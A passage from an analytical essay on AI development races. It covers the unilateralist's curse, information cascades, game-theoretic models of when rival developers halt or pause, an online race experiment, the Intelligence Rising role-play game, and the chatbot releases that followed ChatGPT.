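Members can also leave the decision to the group, whatever they privately believe. They might obey an existing law, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would vote in favour. If five developers each misjudge a harmful release with probability 0.1 but follow the majority, the release goes ahead less than 1% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give a precedent from biology. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines.

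Deferring to the group can also block good releases. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the original paper concedes the principle might not have improved history. Much progress came from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that unilateral successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra unilateralism helped. The bias they describe could still exist in either case.

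Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often manage the problem. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Markets similarly benefit from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

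Much depends on whether an AI release resembles those later drug trials. A staged release does if the developer is willing to stop, but an open-weight release does not. Bostrom and colleagues also expect the unilateralist's curse to be milder when people can undo the action.

### How well these models fit a handful of developers

Granovetter notes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. He describes how Dozier estimated thresholds from the order in which women in 18 Korean villages adopted family planning, then predicted adoption in five other villages. The predictions beat those from standard methods only when the estimates explained more than about half of the variation in thresholds, and some of the data could not have been collected in advance. There is only one AI industry, so researchers cannot estimate thresholds in some industries and test them in others. A developer's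 threshold for releasing a coding tool may also be a poor guide to its threshold for publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon.

Companies also behave differently when there are only a few large ones. Granovetter's rioters respond to what others have already done, without considering who might follow them. A developer with four or five serious rivals can anticipate their responses, as A did in the coordination game above, and may hold back even though its threshold is 0.

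The information cascade model fits less well when developers can choose their timing and move repeatedly. In Banerjee's model, each person acts once, in a fixed order. A developer that can wait, as in Choi and colleagues' model, sees how a rival's release turns out, which is better evidence than the release alone. A wrong cascade should then break once serious faults appear, though some harms take a long time to notice. New generations of AI models also make old evidence less relevant. In one example from Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 survey, a 10% chance that the truth has been redrawn at random is enough to make the next person rely on their own evidence again.

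Repeated decisions make the unilateralist's curse worse. If the five developers each reconsider the harmful release twice more, with independent errors each time, the chance that someone releases it rises from 41% to 79%. In practice, a developer's errors will persist from one review to the next, so the increase should be smaller.

Having more ways to release a model can reveal or hide a developer's evidence. When people can adjust their actions continuously, their choices usually reveal something about their evidence, which prevents a cascade. A developer with a slightly worrying test result might release to fewer users or with stricter limits, and rivals could notice. But adding a single intermediate option can hide information. In another example from the survey, each person's evidence is right 70% of the time and large errors are penalized especially heavily. If the first person can choose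 ½ as well as 0 or 1, they choose ½ whatever their evidence suggests. Similarly, if every developer chose a staged release whatever its tests showed, rivals would learn nothing about those tests from the choice.

Decisions not to release are much harder to see than releases. Suppose five developers have each run the test that is right two times in three, and each acted on its own result. One released and four held back. A rival that sees only the release will put the probability that the technology is safe at 67%. If it also knew about the other four, it would put it at 11%. Announcing a decision to hold back, with the reason, could therefore prevent a mistaken cascade. It could also help restraint spread. Granovetter describes groups in which enough people have privately changed their behaviour to persuade the rest, but the rest do not act because nobody knows this.

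Rivals' conflicting interests are a larger problem. In the basic cascade model, what one person gains does not depend on what others do later, whereas a developer may release mainly to avoid losing customers. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 1992 paper that new information can easily overturn an information cascade, however long it has lasted, but that when people follow because joining is more beneficial the more others join, their conformity gets stronger as the group grows. So if a credible outside test finds a serious fault and developers keep releasing similar models anyway, they were probably competing for customers.

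Private gains also strengthen the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a release is worth −1 to the common good and developers' independent estimates of this have a standard deviation of 1. If five developers consider only the common good, the chance that at least one releases is about 58%. If each also counts a private gain of 0.5, the chance rises to about 84%. Sharing evidence would not remove the effect of private gains.

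A majority vote among developers would not help either if most of them profit from releasing. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote limited to those able to act may already be skewed, because others may have chosen not to acquire the ability. For example, a company that considered frontier models too dangerous to build would have no vote on releasing them.

Fear of a rival can turn concern about safety into a reason to hurry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this a form of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI would cause a disaster with probability 10%, and its rival's with probability 30%. It then believes that building AGI first lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, and it values this reduction more the worse it thinks the disaster would be. The developers most worried about disaster and about their rivals' safeguards therefore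 have the most reason to race. In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the curse, by contrast, a developer that expects more harm is less likely to release.

Their model also applies in reverse to restraint. When something worthwhile needs everyone's participation, any one member can prevent it. If a beneficial pause required all five developers, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, it would fail 41% of the time, even if none of them stood to gain by continuing while the others stopped.

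## Models of stopping: when one developer's halt brings another's

One developer could stop before everyone agreed to, and the others might follow once they saw that it had. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, work out when this would happen between two firms improving the same kind of technology.

In this model, each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops, and it can never restart. After stopping, it still earns money from what it has already built. Its profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's, so if only one firm stops, its profit falls for as long as the other continues.

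While at least one firm is developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The yearly chance of this, called the hazard, depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it drops to zero once both firms have stopped. If the technologies are equally advanced and only one firm stops, the hazard does not change.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) starts from a game in which two countries each choose once, simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can observe the other's actions and respond.

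### Stopping when everyone can see

Suppose a firm's rival has stopped and the firm is considering whether to continue a little longer. Continuing raises its profits at every later date by some percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. The firm should stop once the percentage gain no longer exceeds the hazard:

∂ log π / ∂t ≤ λ,

where π is its yearly profit, t is the number of years it has spent developing, and λ is the hazard. The interest rate doesn't appear because the gain and the risk apply to the same future profits.

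Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm's profit is proportional to (1 + t)^0.20 × (1 + s)^(−0.12), where t and s are the number of years the firm and its rival have spent developing. The gain from continuing is 0.20/(1 + t) a year, and the firm should stop when this falls to the yearly hazard. That happens at year 3 if the hazard is 0.05, since 0.20/4 = 0.05, and at year 1 if it is 0.10.

With a hazard of 0.05, if one firm stops at year 1, the other still continues to year 3, so the early halt makes nobody safer and leaves the firm that stopped worse off. But if both are still going at year 3, either can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop too. Neither firm therefore goes past year 3 or gains by stopping sooner.

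Both firms would prefer to stop together much earlier. If they advance together, each firm's profit grows only in proportion to (1 + t)^0.08, because each one's progress reduces the other's profit. The best joint stopping date is when 0.08/(1 + t) = 0.05, after about seven months. The chance of disaster by then is 3%, compared with 14% by year 3. Between those two dates, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a halt by one does not stop the other. After year 3 they are in a coordination game, and one firm will stop if it sees the other halt.

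Doubling the hazard to 0.10 lowers the total chance of disaster from 14% to just under 10%, because the firms stop two years sooner. This result depends on both firms knowing the hazard.

The example has a single answer because the rival's progress does not change the percentage that a firm gains from its own progress. Fudenberg and Koh also allow that percentage to be larger when the rival is more advanced. The stopping point can then differ between equilibria, but it always lies between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never developed anything, as a monopolist would. The upper bound is the first point at which a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and believed the rival would get no further. That belief makes the firm as optimistic as possible about the profit from continuing, so if it would still stop, the danger must outweigh the gain.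 In the example, both bounds are at year 3.

The bounds move apart when firms compete harder for market share. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, both bounds are about 1.0 units of technology if the firms always split the market evenly. If a one-unit lead gives a firm 73% of the market, the lower bound rises to about 1.9 and the upper bound to about 3.5.

In this second case, a firm already far ahead of a stopped rival has less market share left to win, so a rival's early halt can lead it to stop sooner than a later halt would. If competition for share is intense enough, there is an equilibrium in which one firm stops early for this reason and the other continues for a while before stopping too.

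### When news of a halt travels slowly

The monitoring delay is the time between a developer's halt and the point when its rivals are confident that it has stopped training. Even if the developer announces the halt immediately, this may take months. During that time, the developer that stopped falls behind but is still exposed to the danger its rivals create, so each firm would rather stop second.

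In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year and its rival's progress lowers it at 25%. The interest rate is 10%, and the hazard is so high that disaster comes after one year on average. In multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

- 10 if both firms stop now,
- 1.18 if both race until disaster,
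- 0.74 if one firm stops and its rival never finds out.

Stopping first is worth 9.06 if the rival takes a month on average to find out, and 3.24 if it takes two years. At 15 years it is worth 1.18, the same as racing. With a longer delay, neither firm gains by stopping while the other continues, so endless racing becomes an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. There are still other equilibria in which the firms stop.

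The longest average delay at which stopping first is still worthwhile is

(λ − α + β) / (rα),

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and r is the interest rate. Fifteen years sounds very forgiving, but it comes from the extreme hazard. Suppose instead that the hazard is 0.21, only just above an α of 0.20, with β at 0.05 and r at 0.20. The limit is then 18 months. Slow monitoring matters most when the case for stopping is weak to begin with, which may well describe the period when developers first start to consider it.

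When monitoring is fast enough, both firms always stop eventually, though they may overshoot the point where they would stop with perfect monitoring. Each holds out, hoping the other will stop first. But the firm that stops second gains only the extra profit it earns during the monitoring delay, while every further day of racing leaves both firms worse off. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

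### Doubting that a rival would ever stop

In the model so far, each firm knows that the other would stop if stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever it learns. An example could be a developer that does not believe in the danger.

A firm that is willing to stop can stop first and hope that its rival follows. With the figures above and an average delay of two years, stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is willing to stop and 0.74 if it isn't, compared with 1.18 from racing. Stopping first makes sense if the firm thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival is willing.

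Alternatively, both firms could plan to stop on the same date. Each is then tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the other did stop, waiting for proof lowers the value from 10 to 5.45, because disaster may strike in the meantime. If the other did not stop, waiting raises the value from 0.74 to 1.18, a gain of 0.44, because the firm avoids being left behind. A firm will keep to the date if it thinks there is at least a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

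This gives regions of low, middle and high trust, where trust means the chance a firm gives to its rival's being willing to stop. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these boundaries for different delays:

| Average delay | Low trust: both always race | Middle trust: stopping together and racing are both equilibria | High trust: endless racing is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | below 7% | 7% to 30% | above 30% |
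| 2 years | below 9% | 9% to 17% | above 17% |
| 1 year | below 11% | none | above 11% |
| 1 month | below 5% | none | above 5% |

Faster detection first hurts and then helps two firms that each put the chance at 8%. With a four-year detection delay, they can stop together. Cutting the delay to two years or one year rules that out, because a firm then loses little enough by waiting for proof that it is tempted to wait. If the delay falls to a month, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival will respond so soon.

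In the high-trust region, two willing firms could still race forever through bad luck if each holds out a little too long, but the chance of this falls quickly as trust rises. With a two-year delay and 50% trust, the chance is at most 4.4%.

The trust levels in the table are low because disaster is so close that even a small chance of stopping is worth taking. With a hazard of 0.25, an α of 0.20, a β of 0.15, and the same two-year delay and 10% interest rate, stopping would make sense only if a firm put that chance at one in three or higher.

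Trust also has to be justified. If each of two firms has an independent 50% chance of being willing to stop, there is a 75% chance that at least one is unwilling, in which case the race ends in disaster whatever the other does.

### Pauses that can end, and progress that rivals cannot see

Developers usually talk about slowing down or pausing rather than halting permanently. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let each firm choose its development speed at every moment, from zero to full speed. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, which is slower than full speed. Danger arises only when the leading technology is ahead of safety knowledge, so it persists during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

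The firms can race at full speed forever, or they can "pace", advancing together only as fast as safety knowledge does. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever technology is ahead of safety. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, because each firm can do better by racing whatever its rival does. If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but constant racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between these values, both are equilibria.

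For example, if α is 0.4, β is 0.3 and safety advances at half of full speed, the boundaries are at hazards of 5% and 20% a year. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

In the middle range, the value of a slowdown can depend on what the rival does next. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead slows to the safe pace while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the slowdown is worth 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing all along. If the rival joins it at the safe pace, the value is about 0.370 under the same formulas. The leader should therefore try slowing down if it thinks there is more than about a one in six chance that its rival will join. A reversible pause is a fairly low-risk way to find out, because the leader can start racing again if the rival doesn't join.

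But rivals may not be able to see what a developer has built. In an extension of the model, a company deploys a new capability a fixed time after building it, and rivals find out only at deployment. A firm can use this deployment lag to race ahead in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot easily erase. Racing is an equilibrium at any lag, and so is pacing if the hazard is high enough. For hazards in the middle range, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough.

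In the example above, with an interest rate of 20%, pacing can withstand a lag of about five months if the hazard is 6% a year and about 28 months if it is 10%. A developer that keeps finished models in reserve for half a year would make cooperation impossible in the first case but not in the second.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the monitoring delay hides a developer's halt from its rivals, while the deployment lag hides an acceleration. A developer that has stopped wants its rivals to know, so it should be willing to help them check, but one that has secretly sped up has a strong incentive to obstruct them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators embedded in the company. The extension with the deployment lag assumes that capabilities create danger only after deployment. If internal models are dangerous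 too, a secret race would also expose everyone to risks that only one company knew about.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, approached the problem without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They identify five conditions that make cooperation on safety likelier, and most correspond to quantities in the stopping model:

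- **High trust.** Companies expect one another to cooperate.
- **Low exposure.** A company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't. In the two-firm example, this loss was the 0.44 between racing and stopping unnoticed.
- **Low advantage.** A company gains little by carrying on when others have held back. Before year 3 in the separable example, this gain was large enough that a halt went unanswered.
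- **Shared upside.** Everyone gains a lot if all cooperate, as with the value of 10 from stopping together.
- **Shared downside.** Everyone does badly if nobody cooperates, as with the 1.18 from endless racing.

These conditions can be changed. For example, a developer lowers its exposure if it halts training but keeps selling its existing models, as the stopping model assumes. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) summarizes four strategies from the paper: communicating the risks and benefits of AI, collaborating on technical work, increasing transparency, and creating incentives to meet standards.

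The stopping model suggests that when trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring can make companies wait for proof when they would otherwise have stopped together. But this assumes that trust stays fixed while monitoring improves. Years of clean inspections would presumably increase trust too, and the benefit could then easily outweigh the harm.

Companies can also cooperate on safety without trusting one another if something else penalizes carelessness. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market sooner, don't race to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure make those companies bear more of the cost when a product fails. They add that this kind of cooperation needn't end competition, since companies could keep competing on research while all maintaining an acceptable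 level of safety.

### From the models to real developers

*Racing to Ruin* models development and does not treat release separately. In its model, a company that withheld a finished AI system but kept training its successor would not count as having stopped, and the hazard would be unchanged. A company could also keep releasing products built on its existing technology without adding to the hazard. The paper is therefore a better guide to pauses in training than to delayed launches.

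The model also assumes that danger disappears when development ends. This may be reasonable if the main risk is losing control of a new system during training, but a system already in use may remain dangerous. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at the same level after development stops. A firm then stops only if going further would raise the hazard enough. With a constant hazard, as in the separable example, the firms would never stop, because stopping would not make them safer.

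Disagreement about the danger also affects when developers stop. Suppose in the same example one developer puts the hazard at 0.10 and the other at 0.05. The more worried developer wants both to stop immediately, because even at the start the 8% a year they gain by advancing together is less than its estimate of the hazard. But the other developer will continue to year 3. Stopping alone would not reduce the danger, so the worried developer continues too. As with the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic developer determines the outcome.

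Adding firms does not change the upper bound when every firm can see every halt and knows that the others are willing to stop, because a firm that stops at the bound knows the rest will see it and follow. When firms are unsure whether the others will stop, each additional firm makes a full stop less likely, since a single refusal keeps the race going.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When one of them adopts the level that would be best for all three, the others slow down only part of the way. In Gan's illustrative figures, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall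 from 75% to about 4%. The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. I find the partial response more informative than the exact figures, because a two-firm model in which a rival either stops or carries on cannot represent it.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, halts are permanent, but a real developer that announces a pause can end it. This makes it safer to pause first, because the developer can resume if nobody follows. It also gives rivals less reason to follow, since proof that a competitor has stopped training today is weak evidence that it will still be stopped in three months. Rivals would have to keep checking for as long as the pause lasted. *Racing to Ruin* leaves restarts to future work. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* allows restarts, and in its model the threat that rivals will start racing again can help keep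 a pause in place.

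## Experiments with people in simulated races

In the models above, companies work out their best move and expect their rivals to do the same. Experiments can test how people actually respond when they see a rival take a risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and had them race as rival technology companies. Players did not take fewer risks when the danger was greater. They chose the risky option about 56% of the time whether the maximum chance of losing their earnings was 60% or 90%. Their choices between gambles in a separate task also did not predict how they raced. Both results went against predictions the researchers had registered before collecting any data.

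The main findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after these predictions had failed, and such analyses are more likely to turn up chance patterns.

### The race

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

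In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner, or both players if they tied, then faced a possible setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. Its probability was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

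Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the average earnings, in points, of a player who sticks to one option throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum is 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so Unsafe play is hardly reckless. At 60% and 90%, players who stick to one option are in a coordination game, where each does better by matching the other's choice. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% makes Unsafe play less rewarding but doesn't change which reply is better, which may be partly why the first prediction failed.

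The researchers added the 10% version later, after seeing how people played the other two. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players of the other versions. But the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for sex, age, nationality and attitude to risk. They recruited players for this version months after the 60% one, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. Something other than the risk could therefore explain part of the gap.

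### How players responded to each other

The later analyses cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. They relate each choice to both players' last moves and to who was ahead.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times (e^0.640) as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

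Players already knew the maximum risk from the instructions, so they could learn nothing about the danger from a rival's Unsafe move. This rules out an information cascade, and competition or reciprocity is a more likely explanation.

The same result is mildly encouraging about restraint, because it also means players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival did. Players had only two options, so the coefficient cannot show whether Unsafe moves provoked them or Safe moves reassured them.

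The size of the effect depends on the statistical model. In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, the coefficient is only 0.282, which multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). That model gives each pair its own baseline tendency to play Unsafe. Since the players were strangers, a tendency they shared may have come from responding to each other, in which case the model understates the effect.

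The two types of model also gave different results for how a player's last move affected the next one. In the registered model, people who had just played Unsafe were less likely to play it again, while in the main regressions their own last move made almost no difference.

Neither type of model shows that the rival's move caused the response. A habitually aggressive player may provoke Unsafe moves from the rival, but would keep playing Unsafe whatever the rival did. Accounting for each player's first move helps a little, and lowers the coefficient only from 0.640 to 0.607. Pairing people with a computer that chose its moves at random would be a cleaner test.

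People who chose Unsafe in the first round had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing it in later rounds, compared with people who did not. This odds ratio fell to about 1.2 and was no longer significant at the 5% level when the analysis included recent moves and race position.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). When the model omits the first move, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113).

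When a player had just chosen Safe and the rival had chosen Unsafe, race position had almost no estimated effect on the player's next choice. This case most resembles a careful company losing ground to a reckless one, where fear of falling behind should matter most. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players often got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from the habits of the players who got ahead.

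### A model with four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model to explain how these patterns could persist. In it, each member of a population follows one of four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

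People occasionally switch strategy at random. Otherwise, they compare their earnings with someone else's and may copy that person's strategy. If the other person earns d points more, the probability of copying is 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures how strongly the difference in earnings influences copying. A 2-point gap makes copying 98% likely when β is 2, but a 50-point gap makes it only 62% likely when β is 0.01.

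When β is 2, Always Unsafe dominates if the maximum risk is 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe if it is 60%, and Conditionally Safe if it is 90%. Always Safe does badly at every risk level because a rival can play Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that rival would have only a 10% chance of a setback.

Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90% because it avoids the setback by losing the race. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It earns 16.6 points on average, while the winner averages 11.8. A company just behind a reckless leader would have no such protection if the leader's AI caused a catastrophe.

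With β at 2, the model also predicts that Unsafe play will almost vanish at 90%, but real players chose it more than half the time. The best fit has β at 0.01 and random switching 5% of the time, which means that simulated players respond only weakly to payoffs. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing the data. The model offers a possible explanation of the results but not independent evidence for them.

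### Following other people's guesses

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, studied people who could learn from one another but were not competing. Each participant privately saw a draw from one of two urns. They then took turns guessing aloud which urn it was, and earned money if they were right. Like the developers with private safety tests in the earlier example, participants knew what others had chosen but not what evidence the others had.

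When the early guesses agreed, cascades formed most of the time. People will therefore sometimes follow others against their own evidence, even when the only benefit of conforming is a better chance of being right.

Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment and added versions with majority rule and with rewards for conformity. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) reported that cascades failed to form in their version, and their paper's title links this to "limited depth of reasoning". Someone who doubts that earlier participants thought carefully has less reason to follow them.

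Identical choices also do not prove that a cascade has formed. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, asked participants for their beliefs as well as their choices. People in a cascade would make the same choice whatever private evidence they received, while people in a herd choose alike but could still change their minds if the evidence were strong enough. Among AI developers, this distinction determines whether an alarming result from a company's own tests could still stop it from joining a run of releases.

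### Role-playing the AI industry

Role-playing games give players many more options than Safe and Unsafe, but allow less experimental control. In Intelligence Rising, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. They compete to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, every team chooses policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it can keep either decision secret. A facilitator decides the results, sometimes by rolling dice.

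*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) described an earlier version of the game, which had been played at 30 events, as a way to explore plausible futures and find the decisions that matter. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where many people worry about risks from AI. The rest were for existing groups, including think tanks, university courses, AI companies and insurers, and usually had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

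When all research was public, the companies almost always raced. They poached researchers from one another, put off safety work until late in the game, and tried to get governments to pay for that work. Sometimes a public breakthrough led several companies to attempt the most advanced AI in the same turn. This looks like a release cascade if one of the teams had made the breakthrough. But the facilitator sometimes introduced the breakthrough as an outside discovery, and in those cases the companies were responding to a shared outside event, not to another company's release.

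In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to delay over safety concerns, but no team took it. Players sometimes agreed to pause development before anyone had built such a system, and those games often went better.

Cooperation usually required governments to step in, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. The prospects for cooperation were best when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on ways to verify compliance. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. How easily a team could cheat depended on how much effort the players had put into verification.

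In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Neither the preemption models nor Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment includes this response. The risk of attack makes a visible lead dangerous for the leader as well as for everyone else.

These findings rely heavily on the facilitators' memories, because they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Each facilitator listed recurring patterns, using the forms as a reminder, and then they sorted the lists into themes together. They described most of the patterns with words like "often" and "usually" instead of counts. The three facilitators had also designed the game and decided what players' actions achieved.

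The designers also built some of the racing into the game by setting it up so that companies would get ahead of regulation unless governments acted early. In 2023 they introduced a version with a set of policies for governing frontier AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues exclude games that used it, so their findings cannot show whether those policies would have helped.

No team delayed deployment, which is still striking given how many players knew about the risks. However, teams often reached the most advanced AI only on the final turn, when waiting meant never deploying it. A real company could wait and release the same model a few months later.

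### From players to companies

Fernández Domingos and Han's participants received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more. A setback cost an outright winner a little over £2. People may take more risks with so little money than a company would with its future, although executives can also gamble with other people's money. The instructions may also have encouraged racing by describing the goal as "technological supremacy".

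A company's decision passes through managers, lawyers and safety staff, any of whom might slow it down or speed it up. Researchers can recruit people with relevant experience, as Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) did when they studied financial market professionals in *Information Cascades*. But a professional playing alone does not have to persuade a board or answer to investors.

The players also knew far more about each other than AI developers do. After every round, they saw their rival's move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. In the stopping models, delays in learning what a rival is doing can keep a race going, but this experiment had no such delays.

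The setback affected only the player who suffered it, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when one company's mistake harms everyone. If the harm were shared, losing the race would no longer keep a trailing player safe, and that player would have more reason to want both sides to slow down. But a player who expected the rival to cause the disaster anyway might see little point in holding back, as in the shared-catastrophe example earlier.

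The players also never faced an irreversible release. A player who answered an Unsafe move with another could return to Safe in the next round, and each further Safe round lowered their share of Unsafe moves and so their chance of a setback. A developer that answers a rival's open-weight release with its own cannot take the weights back.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing whether monitoring, binding commitments, liability or a coordinated slowdown can interrupt these exchanges of Unsafe moves. An experiment closer to an AI release would give several players private test results on similar products and penalize all of them if anyone released a dangerous one. Letting only some groups withdraw a product could also show whether people take more care when a release is permanent or still follow their rivals.

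## ChatGPT, its rivals' responses and release dates since

Unlike the players in these experiments, who saw every move their rivals made, AI developers often have to act on rumours, and a rumour may have started the best-known run of AI releases. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By the middle of March 2023, Google had announced its chatbot Bard, Microsoft had put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and Anthropic had released Claude. Although this looks like a release cascade, all three companies had chatbot technology, or access to it, before ChatGPT appeared, and some might have released a chatbot at about the same time anyway.

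### A rumour and a two-week deadline

Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it. NDTV quotes Amodei's explanation from a February 2026 podcast: "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race".

Anthropic held Claude back, but its work on the model may still have sped up OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later.

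OpenAI may have known that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that Anthropic planned to wait. In the coordination game described earlier, a firm releases first if it expects its rival to release anyway. A public promise from Anthropic to hold Claude back might have removed that reason to hurry, but only if OpenAI believed it.

The Reuters account comes from four unnamed people describing events more than three years old, but the New York Times published a similar account in February 2023. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison cites that article as reporting that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly so that other companies would not upstage it, and that ChatGPT's success came as a surprise.

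Two weeks is too short to train a large language model, so OpenAI could only speed up the launch of a system it had mostly built already. ChatGPT ran on a model from the company's existing GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI warned on launch day that the chatbot sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and users soon found many.

OpenAI spent much longer on GPT-4, its next and stronger model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testing took six months. Since GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, testing must have begun by about mid-September 2022, well before ChatGPT's launch. GPT-4 would therefore probably have come out in early 2023 whatever Anthropic did.

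### Google decides to release a chatbot

Google (2023) says it had already been using large language models in the background for years, in products such as Gmail and Translate. It had also let some of the public try LaMDA, its conversational model, through a limited test app.

At a company meeting after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean answered that Google had similar capabilities, but that moving too quickly would be a major "reputational risk" because Google was so much larger than OpenAI. The exchange appears in iiab.live's *Bard (chatbot)*, a copy of the Wikipedia article as it stood in May 2023.

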